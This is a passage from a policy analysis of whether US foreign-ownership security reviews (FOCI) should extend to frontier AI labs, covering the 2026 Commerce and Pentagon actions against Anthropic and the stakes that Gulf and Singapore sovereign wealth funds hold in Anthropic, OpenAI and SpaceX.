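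An instruction is an order to the department's own offices and binds companies mainly through their contracts, so it leaves the contract language to a separate procurement regulation. The department proposed the rule in May 2026, more than six years after Congress passed section 847, and it does not bind contractors until the department issues a final version. The proposal may also fit unclassified work badly, because it borrows the definition used for cleared companies. A contractor with no classified information or contracts could argue that it can never meet that definition.

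Whether these rules cover a lab depends on what the department buys and for how much, not on how powerful the lab's model is. For example, a lab that sells the Army a $3 million subscription would be below the threshold. A lab that sells the Army $40 million of the same service it offers to banks would be above the threshold but exempt, unless an official overrides the exemption. A lab that builds a special model for Army logistics for $40 million would be covered. The exempt lab may have the most powerful model of the three. The rules don't cover a lab with no defense business, and the instruction does not cover unclassified sales to civilian agencies.

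### Two actions that took other routes

In 2026 the government acted twice against Anthropic on national-security grounds, and neither action was a FOCI case.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order expressly included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the order as a measure to limit foreign access. The stated grounds were concern over technologies essential to national security and a dispute about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the order. It cut off every customer because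 foreign users were difficult to separate from American ones. The models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in the online journal Lawfare.

The order concerned users and staff, and the reported grounds did not include foreign ownership. A foreign shareholder would have kept its shares, its votes and any board papers, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic would have lost access to the model. A FOCI review would start with the shareholder and would deal with the engineer only where classified work was involved, through a technology control plan.

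The Pentagon's action began as a dispute over contract terms. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and he signed the formal determination on March 3. He used two statutes, which led to cases in two courts.

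One was section 3252 of title 10, which lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) described this authority as normally reserved for use against foreign adversaries. Government lawyers told the court that the section 3252 designation would not stop defense contractors from using Claude in other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post on the law firm Wiley's website. On August 27, the California court ruled the designation unlawful. It held that the statute covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

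The government won under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk that the law covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive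 in three major cases since 2018.

The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to the California court's summary, he objected to Anthropic's contract terms and its "hostile" dealings with the press, and claimed that the company had sought a role in approving operations and that its leaders had questioned one use of Claude. None of these reasons involves a foreign owner or investor. The closest the dispute came to foreign influence was the government's argument that Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk, to which the company's head of public-sector business replied that its personnel undergo US clearance vetting, according to the website AIChief.

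Commentators disagree with the appeals court about how far the 2018 law extends. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key terms, although Congress had made clear that it was concerned with other threats. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what conduct is safe. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but the uncertainty it describes is real. The same department that gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance later excluded its product. Passing a FOCI review therefore does not protect a lab from exclusion on other grounds, and a lab with no foreign investors could also be excluded.

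### What RAND says about borrowing security rules

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the research organization RAND examined whether the rules of other high-risk industries could serve as models for AI. They compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care companies, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They concluded that a successful regime needs a capable authority, clear security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When one of these is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps. They also recommended matching the burden to each company's risk and capacity, and consulting those affected.

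By that standard, the FOCI rules would only partly suit AI. DCSA is an established authority with a form, annual reviews and 18 months' experience with at least one lab. The requirements are clear for classified documents but barely cover model weights. Enforcement means refusing or withdrawing a clearance or contract, so it gives the government no leverage over a lab that wants neither.

RAND outlines three possible regimes for AI developers. Under the strictest, Congress would impose security standards on every high-risk developer, with inspections and penalties. Under the second, the government would authorize developers for federal use if they met its standards. Under the third, an industry body would certify its members. A further option is self-regulation with more government help. Mitch and colleagues rate the mandatory standards highest for security and compliance, but also find that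 they would burden industry the most.

FOCI most resembles authorization for federal use, which RAND rates in the middle on all three counts. Such a regime covers only developers that choose to do business with the government, and it can't be too strict, or they might stay away. A lab might likewise forgo a small defense contract if DCSA asked it to give up a large foreign investor. RAND's proposals mostly concern how well a developer protects its systems, through audits, incident reports and attempts to break in. A FOCI review adds questions about who could persuade the developer to grant access to them.

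### Should the test cover private research?

Supporters of an extension can cite the June order as evidence that the government already treats frontier models as a national-security matter. The order cut off foreign users but did not restrict foreign shareholders, lenders or hosts, some of whom might be better placed to obtain the weights. FOCI reviews cover those relationships, including loans and side agreements that an audit of a lab's computers would miss.

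The process would also be more orderly than in 2026, when Anthropic learned of one restriction from a letter and another from social media. In a FOCI case, a company gets a published definition, a list of factors, time to propose a plan, and an appeal. On access to models, RUSI similarly argues that without shared standards each lab has to negotiate with the government alone and is easier to pressure.

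Opponents can reasonably reply that a FOCI finding depends on officials' judgment. In the California case, the judge found that officials had used a security law to punish a critic. Every large lab has foreign customers, suppliers or staff, so an official who wanted to punish one could find foreign influence almost anywhere. Requiring a foreign interest would therefore limit this kind of abuse only slightly.

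Another objection is that the present system depends on consent. The government owns the classified information, and a company accepts the rules in return for access to it. Private research involves no such agreement, so Congress would have to pass a law defining which labs, models and secrets the rules covered. Speed is also a problem, because labs release new models every few months and Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. The stricter instruments would also require more outside directors, and the pool of them is already small.

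The test could also have large drawbacks. Labs need enormous amounts of capital, and foreign investors would pay less for shares without voting or information rights, or would invest elsewhere. The June order suggests that a crude nationality rule could affect users of every nationality, since Anthropic found it simpler to shut off everyone than to sort its users. RAND warns that strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. Foreign governments could also still use models whose developers publish the weights, and RUSI reports that these models have narrowed the gap.

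Mitch and colleagues do not name a best option because much depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be. They say that strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a milder view of the risk supports lighter rules. A government that took the danger seriously would still have a stronger case for limiting foreign access than for policing foreign influence, because it can define what counts as a copy of the weights, and the loss of a copy is permanent. To police influence over releases and refusals, officials would have to judge whether a lab had made a decision for its own reasons or to please an investor, and they might be tempted to object mainly to decisions they disliked.

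## How would the test treat sovereign wealth funds such as MGX?

MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi, one of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), set up in 2024 to invest in artificial intelligence. It owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026. State-backed investors from Qatar, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Oman have also put money into one or more of these companies. Most of these investors are sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that a state owns or controls. The FOCI rules treat them all as foreign interests. The harder questions are how much they own, what their stakes would let them do, and how DCSA would weigh the governments behind them.

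### Who controls MGX?

Abu Dhabi launched MGX with two founding partners, Mubadala and G42, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Mubadala is a state fund with about $385 billion, and G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) names Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan as MGX's chairman. He also chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

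The government is therefore connected to MGX through both Mubadala's money and the chairman. The exact split of shares between the founding partners makes little difference, because if Mubadala holds most of MGX, a state fund owns it, and if G42 does, a company with the same chairman controls it. MGX would be a foreign interest even without these links, because it is a business formed under foreign law. The links matter at the next step, when DCSA considers whether a foreign government owns or controls the investor.

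MGX's first fund slightly complicates this picture because part of its money came from outside Abu Dhabi. The fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. Dina lists regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions among the outside investors, and suggests that MGX now looks more like a global asset manager than a traditional Gulf state fund.

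That description may be fair, but it has little effect on the FOCI analysis. In most investment funds, the outside investors supply money and receive a share of the profits, while the manager picks the investments and votes the shares. If MGX's fund works this way, a European pension plan could supply a tenth of the money and have no say over the fund's Anthropic shares. If the outside investors could replace the manager or block its decisions, MGX would still be a foreign interest, but the argument that a state controls it would be weaker.

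Outside investors can also restrain a manager indirectly. Pension funds want returns, and a manager that harmed one of its portfolio companies to please a government might struggle to raise another fund. MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, so it has a reputation to protect. This restraint works only if investors find out what the manager did, and a quiet request for a technical briefing would not show up in the fund's returns.

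MGX's outside investors make it harder to clear in one respect. Some of them are arms of other governments, so a single shareholding in a lab could represent several states. If the stake reached 5%, DCSA could insist on knowing who all the investors are, and some of them might object.

### What the funds have bought

The table lists the main purchases that the funds or the labs have made public. Each valuation is for the whole company at the time of the purchase.

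| Investor | Company | Purchases | Estimated stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 at $380 billion; joined a $65 billion round in May 2026 at $965 billion; bought more in the November 2026 listing at $83 a share | At least 1.5%, probably under 5% |
| MGX | OpenAI | First invested in October 2024 at $157 billion; made five further investments, most recently as a co-leader of the $122 billion round of March 2026 at $852 billion | No reliable estimate |
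| MGX | SpaceX, through xAI | Joined xAI's $20 billion round in early 2026 at about $230 billion | Under 1.5% from this round |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | SpaceX, through xAI | Put $3 billion into the same xAI round | About 0.25% |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Invested more than once, including in the $65 billion round | No reliable estimate |
| Qatar Investment Authority | SpaceX, through xAI | Joined an xAI round in December 2024 | No reliable estimate |
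| Oman Investment Authority | SpaceX, through xAI | Joined the December 2024 round | No reliable estimate |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Co-led the $65 billion round | No reliable estimate |

Varghese is the source for most of MGX's rounds. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) gives the best overview of the Saudi, Omani and Qatari money in xAI. The Saudi state's link to SpaceX runs through Humain, an AI company backed by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Humain wants to build and sell AI itself and could make commercial use of what it learned, so it is arguably a greater concern than a fund that only wants a return.

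The Qatari fund had already invested in Anthropic before its latest purchase, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, co-led the $65 billion round, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, and is one of the company's biggest backers, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that it plans to keep its investment now that the shares trade publicly. GIC may well own more of Anthropic than MGX does, although it attracts much less criticism.

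### Estimating MGX's stake in Anthropic

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the closing price of $97.17 on November 19, the first day of trading. Because that gain excludes what MGX paid for the shares, the stake must be worth more than $20 billion at that price. Dividing $20 billion by Anthropic's market value at the same price gives a minimum for the percentage of the company that MGX owns.

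Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's 1.94 billion shares at 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in all. At $97.17 each, those shares gave Anthropic a market value of $1.29 trillion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) gives a value of $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83, which scales up to the same figure at $97.17. The $20 billion gain equals 1.5% of that market value, or about 206 million shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns slightly more, between 237 million and 241 million shares.

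MGX's minimum stake would fall to 1.1% if everyone exercised their stock options and similar rights. Counting those rights as shares, Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion at the close. The 1.5% figure is more useful for FOCI purposes because Question 1 on the SF 328 concerns existing shares, and conversion rights are disclosed separately.

The true stake depends on what MGX paid. If its average price was a quarter of the closing price, a $20 billion gain means a stake of about $27 billion, or 2.1%. If it paid half the closing price, the stake is $40 billion, or 3.1%. The February round was priced at very roughly a quarter of the closing price, and the May round at somewhat over half. MGX also owned some shares before February, which presumably cost less, and bought some in the listing, which cost more. A stake of 2% to 3% would be consistent with these prices, but it could be a little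 outside that range.

The maximum size of MGX's stake is less certain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that no venture capital firm owns more than 5% of Anthropic, but this may not cover MGX, which is not a conventional venture capital firm. MGX's budget also gives reason to doubt a stake that large. A 5% stake was worth about $65 billion at the close, so with a gain of $20 billion, MGX would have had to pay about $45 billion, nearly all of its $49 billion fund. That fund had already invested in 14 companies. MGX could have used other money as well, but it would have needed a great deal of it.

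MGX might have to be reported on the form even if it owns less than 5% of the company, because Question 1 applies to each class of shares. Amazon and Google hold their 28% of Anthropic in a separate non-voting class, so the ordinary voting class makes up at most 72% of the total. An investor with 3.6% of the whole company, all in voting shares, would own at least 5% of that class. MGX could be close to the threshold if it holds voting shares and its true stake is near the top of the range.

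The form also requires a company to add together smaller holdings from the same country. In March 2024, Mubadala agreed to buy nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to bankruptcy filings. That was close to 3% of Anthropic at the time, and later rounds have diluted it. If Mubadala kept the shares, the Emirati total could exceed 5% of the voting class even if MGX's holding alone does not. If Mubadala transferred them to MGX, the $20 billion gain already includes them. Anthropic's lawyers would need to know which happened before they filled in the form.

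### Following the money through xAI

Humain owns an estimated 0.25% of SpaceX. Its $3 billion investment in xAI's $20 billion round bought about 1.3% of xAI, which was reportedly valued at about $230 billion. The merger then valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company and Humain's share became 0.26%. SpaceX sold $75 billion of new shares in its June listing at a value of about $1.77 trillion, which would have reduced Humain's stake to 0.25%, worth about $4.4 billion at that valuation. The estimate assumes that Humain has neither bought nor sold shares since.

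Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. Its investment has grown in value, but its percentage stake is now so small that it would matter under the test only if Humain also had special rights or a separate business relationship.

MGX joined the same round for an undisclosed amount. The entire remaining $17 billion would have bought only about 1.4% of SpaceX, and other investors took part too, so MGX's stake from that round must be smaller. MGX may have bought other SpaceX shares, and Hancock reports that two other Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, invested in SpaceX in 2022. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs International Holding Company, which controls Alpha Dhabi. In its form, SpaceX would have to treat all of these as one country's holdings and probably as affiliated ones.

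A comparable calculation isn't possible for OpenAI because the price of a given stake changed so much between rounds. A 5% stake cost less than $8 billion when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, and about $43 billion when it was valued at $852 billion. Estimating MGX's stake would require knowing how much it paid in each of its six investments and how much later rounds diluted the early ones.

### The factors applied to each fund

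Nearly every investor in the table is state-owned, so state ownership cannot explain why DCSA would treat them differently from one another. The differences would come mostly from the other factors, which concern the home government as much as the fund.

The UAE's record includes a serious hacking case. In September 2021, the US Justice Department announced that three former members of the US intelligence community or military would pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking work for an Emirati company. Reuters had reported in 2019 that Emirati officials used the hacking program to spy on dissidents, journalists and some Americans. The case bears on the test's factor for espionage against US targets. It also bears on the factor for unauthorized transfers of technology, because the men had exported defense services without a license. MGX did not exist at the time, but its chairman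 is the UAE's national security adviser, so it is hard to treat the fund as separate from the government's security policy.

The manual has no factor for other positions held by an investor's chairman. DCSA could consider Sheikh Tahnoon's government role as part of the "source, nature and extent" of the influence, or under the general factor for anything else that shows an ability to control the company. It would probably want to know whether information that MGX receives as an investor reaches officials who work for him in that role. A rule separating MGX's staff from his government staff would help, but he could still use what he learns as chairman in his government work.

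China is the other main concern. G42 once owned Chinese technology investments and used Huawei equipment, and it said in 2024 that it had sold the investments. DCSA would want evidence that G42 had cut these ties completely. It might also ask about newer deals. Dina reports that MGX has been considering a multibillion-dollar transaction involving DayOne, a Singapore data-center company that began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese operator. Such a deal would create a business relationship that DCSA would need to understand, though it would not prove that any technology had been transferred.

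In the UAE's favor, the country hosts US forces, and the United States named it a "major defense partner" in 2024. The two governments also set up an AI Acceleration Partnership in 2025, which covers AI infrastructure and supply chains. These are signs of trust between the governments, but the factor in the manual concerns agreements on industrial security and the exchange of information. A partnership to build data centers would not oblige the UAE to protect American classified documents, so DCSA would probably give it limited weight.

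GIC would pass more easily, because Singapore is a close US defense partner with no comparable public case against it, and GIC's role is to earn a return on government reserves. If GIC and MGX each held 2.5% of Anthropic on identical terms, DCSA could reasonably take no action on GIC and require a board resolution for MGX. Qatar hosts the largest US air base in the Middle East, which would help its fund. Saudi Arabia's fund would have a conviction counting against it. In 2022, a US jury found a former Twitter employee guilty of acting as a Saudi agent by looking up users' private data, which is relevant to an AI lab that holds millions of private conversations. Oman's fund appears in only one early xAI round, and the merger has probably diluted whatever it owns.

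MGX also differs from the other funds because it has stakes in three rival developers. Its directors reviewed Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX at one board meeting in October 2026, and Varghese reports that they noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Revenue is far less sensitive than model weights, and the press was reporting both companies' figures, but the meeting shows how one investor can bring together information about rivals. If each lab gave MGX a harmless-looking summary of its training costs and next release, someone who read all three could learn which lab was ahead and which techniques were working.

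The FOCI rules deal poorly with MGX's stakes in three competing labs, because DCSA assesses one company at a time. Each lab's form would show MGX's stake in that lab but not in its competitors. DCSA could find the other stakes if all three labs applied for clearances, or if it searched the news. It could then ask MGX to use separate staff for each lab, as investment banks do when they advise competing clients. Holding several small stakes can also weaken an investor, since no single lab depends on it and none will want to tell it much.

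If MGX has no special rights, the published rules would probably require a board resolution for its stake in Anthropic. The resolution would also have to cover any related Emirati holders. This is an interpretation, since DCSA has made no public decision on MGX. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance is weak evidence of how DCSA would treat the stake, because the clearance is undated and may predate some of the purchases MGX made, of which there were at least three in 2026.

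### Two precedents: GlobalFoundries and TikTok

GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker that also does defense work, is the closest precedent. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has been its majority owner for more than a decade. In 2015, CFIUS cleared GlobalFoundries' purchase of IBM's chip factories, which had made secure chips for the US military. In 2023, the Defense Department gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract, worth up to $3.1 billion, for secure chips.

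Mubadala owns a majority of GlobalFoundries, so the company would normally need one of the three heavier instruments for classified work. If that work involved proscribed information, a proxy agreement or voting trust would also let the company avoid the waiver otherwise required under state control. These conclusions are inferred from the rules. The company's actual agreements could divide the work among subsidiaries with different instruments, and could also include promises to CFIUS about the commercial business.

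The government accepted Mubadala as the majority owner of GlobalFoundries, so it can presumably accept MGX with a few percent of Anthropic. The argument is strong on ownership, but the cases differ in other ways. The military had a reason to find a solution for GlobalFoundries because it had few other American sources for the chips that IBM made, whereas it can choose among several AI labs. Model weights are also harder to protect from an owner than chips are. A foreign owner would need the design and a factory to copy a chip, but could run a copy of the weights on rented machines.

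A majority owner has to accept outside directors, security plans and annual reviews, while an investor with 2% may face only a resolution. This difference makes sense if power grows with the stake, but less sense if the main danger is access to information, because a small investor on friendly terms with management might see documents that a majority owner behind a proxy agreement cannot.

The US government has already accepted MGX as part of the solution to a foreign-influence problem. In January 2026, the American business of the video app TikTok, which holds data on well over 100 million Americans, moved into a new joint venture to satisfy a law against control by China and other "foreign adversaries". The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%, and an MGX executive joined the board.

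This is useful evidence of political trust, but the legal test was very different from FOCI. The TikTok law applies only to a short list of hostile countries that doesn't include the UAE, while the FOCI rules apply to investors from every country. At a company seeking a facility clearance, a 15% stake with a board seat would probably lead to a security control agreement.

### Do small stakes buy influence?

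Much of the public criticism concerns whose money the labs take. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company argued in a policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper focused on the Chinese Communist Party and did not mention that Abu Dhabi, a monarchy that Biddle calls a repressive dictatorship, owns part of Anthropic.

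The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it would not decide a FOCI review, because a repressive government with no power over a lab falls outside the FOCI definition. Biddle's argument is more relevant to the harm that such power could do. If Abu Dhabi gained influence over a lab, it would have obvious uses for a model that could monitor dissidents or filter criticism of its rulers.

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, is more concerned with control. She points out that foreign governments account for $5.3 trillion of the $10.5 trillion in investment pledged to the United States since 2025, including $1.4 trillion from the UAE and $1.2 trillion from Qatar, though she accepts that some of this may never arrive. She worries that companies whose models now help the military select targets and analyze intelligence depend on investors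 who are often hard to identify and who could influence how the companies are run. Holding companies and layered funds can also hide links to China.

Rostoum is right that ownership can be opaque, and the FOCI form exists partly for that reason. Her argument about influence is less complete, because she gives no example of a state investor changing a lab's decision. She also explains that the law can let a foreign investor share in a company's profits while barring it from the company's controlled technology. This helps the other side, because if that barrier holds, a foreign fund can invest without gaining the company's knowledge.

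The simplest defense of the labs is that a holder of 2% or 3% loses every vote that the other shareholders oppose. At Anthropic it would lose even with many allies, because the founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). MGX bought its latest shares in a public offering, where all buyers of the same stock get the same rights.

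When FTX sold its shares in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. But in a memo to staff that *WIRED* published in July 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.

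Amodei distinguished a purely financial stake from large data centers in the Gulf, which he feared could give authoritarian governments real power over AI. He also conceded the critics' best point, that an investor who might join the next funding round has some soft power over a company that will need the money, even without votes. He proposed accepting money that came without conditions and refusing if investors asked for more.

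That plan is reasonable, but it relies on the company's willpower when it most needs cash. This is a practical concern with MGX because it invests in the same labs repeatedly. It has put money into OpenAI six times, and its spokesperson presented repeated investment in Anthropic as a deliberate strategy. A lab's managers would know what MGX wanted without being told. They might drop a plan that would annoy Abu Dhabi before anyone there objected, and no form would record that decision.

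A sovereign wealth fund's bargaining power over a lab depends on the lab's other sources of money. Anthropic was in a weaker position in 2025 than it is now. Its November listing raised more than $81 billion from the public, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic still has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to fund, but it can now sell shares to the public. MGX could threaten to sell its own shares, though it would lose money if the price fell. OpenAI is still private and has to persuade a smaller group of very rich investors each time it raises money, so a Gulf fund probably has more bargaining power there.

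Supporters of Gulf investment also argue that American labs need the money to stay ahead of China. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, who calls the Gulf an "external accelerator" for the United States. If American companies refused the money, the Gulf states could invest it in Chinese developers or build more of their own. A small stake in an American lab gives Abu Dhabi a financial reason to want the lab to succeed and to avoid a scandal that would cut the value of its shares.

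US policy has mostly taken this side. In February 2025, President Trump ordered faster reviews for investors from allied countries, on condition that they keep their distance from China and other adversaries. Rostoum notes the irony that President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in 1975, when Americans feared that oil exporters would use their new wealth to buy up US companies, and Washington now asks the same region for trillions of dollars.

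A lab can seek a fund's money and still limit what the fund learns. For stakes this small, setting those limits would be the sensible use of a FOCI-style review. The lab could disclose the whole chain of owners, add up each country's holdings, and promise to give state investors no technical information beyond what it publishes. These terms would barely affect an investor that wanted only a financial return, so a fund's refusal would suggest that it wanted something more.

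## When do voting, board or information rights turn a minority stake into influence?

A shareholder with 2% or 3% of a company rarely decides a vote, so a small investor's influence comes mostly from its contractual rights. DCSA would treat a fund that gets only a share of the profits very differently from one with the same number of shares that can also read the board's papers, name a director and block a merger.

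### Eight rights, ranked

The table ranks the rights by how much power they give over a company's decisions, from least to most. The FOCI rules contain no such ranking. The last column is an interpretation that assumes Americans control the company and the investor's home government raises no special concern.

| Right | Power over decisions | Access to secrets | SF 328 question | Likely instrument |
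|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic interest only | None | None | 1, from 5% of a class | None, or a board resolution |
| Information rights | Almost none | Potentially the most | 5 | Board resolution with written limits on what the investor receives |
| Right to invest in later rounds | Little; it protects the investor's percentage | Terms of the new round | 5 | Board resolution |
| Ordinary votes | Little for a small holder | Same as other shareholders | 1; also 4 if the votes can decide an election | None, or a board resolution |
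| Convertible debt | Little until conversion or default, then possibly a lot | Whatever the loan terms require | 6 | Special board resolution, or new loan terms |
| Board observer | Can argue but not vote | Board papers and discussions | 5, and arguably 9 | Board resolution with conditions, or a security control agreement |
| Director | One vote | Board papers, and answers from managers | 4 and 5; also 3 if the director is not American | Security control agreement |
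| Veto over named decisions | Can stop those decisions alone | None by itself | 4 and 5 | Security control agreement, or heavier if the vetoes amount to control |

A veto gives an investor more influence than a board seat because the rest of the board can outvote one director, but nobody can outvote the holder of a veto. How much influence it gives depends on what the investor can block. A veto limited to new shares that rank ahead of the investor's own protects its money, while a veto over the annual budget, the choice of chief executive or the location of a data center gives it a role in running the company. Brower and Capito's advice in Corporate Compliance Insights to expect heavier mitigation for vetoes applies mainly to these broader ones.

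The right to invest in later rounds is common in start-up finance. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a model contract from the US trade association for venture capital, requires the company to offer new shares to its major investors first. Each can buy enough to keep its percentage. For example, if a lab with 100 million shares issued 25 million more, a fund holding 4 million would fall from 4% to 3.2%. The right would let the fund buy 1 million of the new shares and stay at 4%. According to the contract's notes, investors often waive the right but value the negotiating position it gives them.

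Convertible debt is the hardest right to classify. It is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so a lender with no votes may suddenly gain a large block of them. Amazon got part of its stake in Anthropic through notes that turned into shares when Anthropic went public. A foreign lender with similar notes would appear under Question 6.

The rules do not mention board observers. The eCFR text calls for a security control agreement when a foreign interest is "entitled to representation" on the board, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a non-voting observer counts as representation. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024. It gave up the seat while antitrust regulators, who evidently thought influence without a vote was possible, were examining the two companies' relationship.

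### What an investor can learn

Information rights can endanger a lab's secrets more than a board seat does, even though they give an investor no power over the lab's budget. Under the NVCA's model terms, a major investor may visit the company's premises, examine its books and question its officers, while a director mostly sees summaries. A director also owes legal duties to the company, whereas an investor has usually promised only to keep what it learns confidential. If the investor breaks that promise, the lab cannot take the knowledge back.

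Under the model contract, the company can withhold trade secrets and other confidential information from an inspection, and it can send an observer out of the room to protect them. It can also refuse inspections by a competitor, but a financial firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of each rival and cannot name a director at any of them. MGX, which has small stakes in three labs, might therefore keep its inspection rights at all of them. A lab could object that MGX is an affiliate of G42, an AI company with the same chairman, but the lab would have to show that someone controls both.

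The confidentiality clause has a larger gap. It lets an investor share what it learns with its affiliates, partners and stockholders in the ordinary course of business, as long as it tells them to keep the information confidential. That is sensible for a venture fund reporting to a pension plan, but a sovereign wealth fund's stockholder is a government. Read literally, the clause would let the fund pass a lab's reports to a ministry.

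A lab can close most of these gaps by choosing what it provides. It can provide audited accounts, quarterly revenue and a list of shareholdings, but withhold site visits, technical briefings, test results for unreleased models and security reviews. It can also name the individuals who may read the reports and forbid them to pass anything on. The model document has an optional clause that denies foreign investors technical information. According to its notes, a promise to provide only financial information may work better, because it is often unclear what counts as technical. Even financial reports need care, since a monthly computing bill could reveal when a lab began training a large model.

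The CFIUS rule on smaller investments fits this problem better than the FOCI definition does. In the sensitive kinds of business it covers, a small stake comes under review if the investor gets access to "material non-public technical information", a board or observer seat, or a role in certain decisions. Any of these is enough, so a 2% investor with a right to engineering briefings could fall under CFIUS review and still leave the lab free of FOCI. The information must concern critical technology or infrastructure, which excludes ordinary financial results. Whether a lab's training methods qualify depends largely on export controls.

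### Anthropic: a special share and a trust

Anthropic's voting structure limits what any outside shareholder can win by voting. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, and the public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board through its own class of shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the general vote chooses the other three.

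A fund with 2% of the company, all in Class A, would therefore have about 1.5% of the general vote, which cannot elect a director while the founders vote together. If most of the founders cannot agree, however, their share votes in the same proportions as Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fund's weight would then double to about 3%, which is still small, but investors acting together could affect a close vote. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days, and Class A would then elect the three directors alone.

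The trust would still elect the other four directors. Its current trustees choose new ones, so a foreign shareholder has no right to appoint a trustee. The four trustees serving in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. DCSA would still want to check them, because when a trust is among a company's owners, the Department of Defense form collects the names and citizenship of its trustees, beneficiaries and creators.

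Anthropic's founders can apparently override the trust if they have the employees' support (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Employees are due to receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no right to profits. Question 1 of the SF 328 applies to each class of shares separately, so if engineers from one foreign country together owned 5% of Class E, Anthropic might have to list them, even though the shares would have no resale value.

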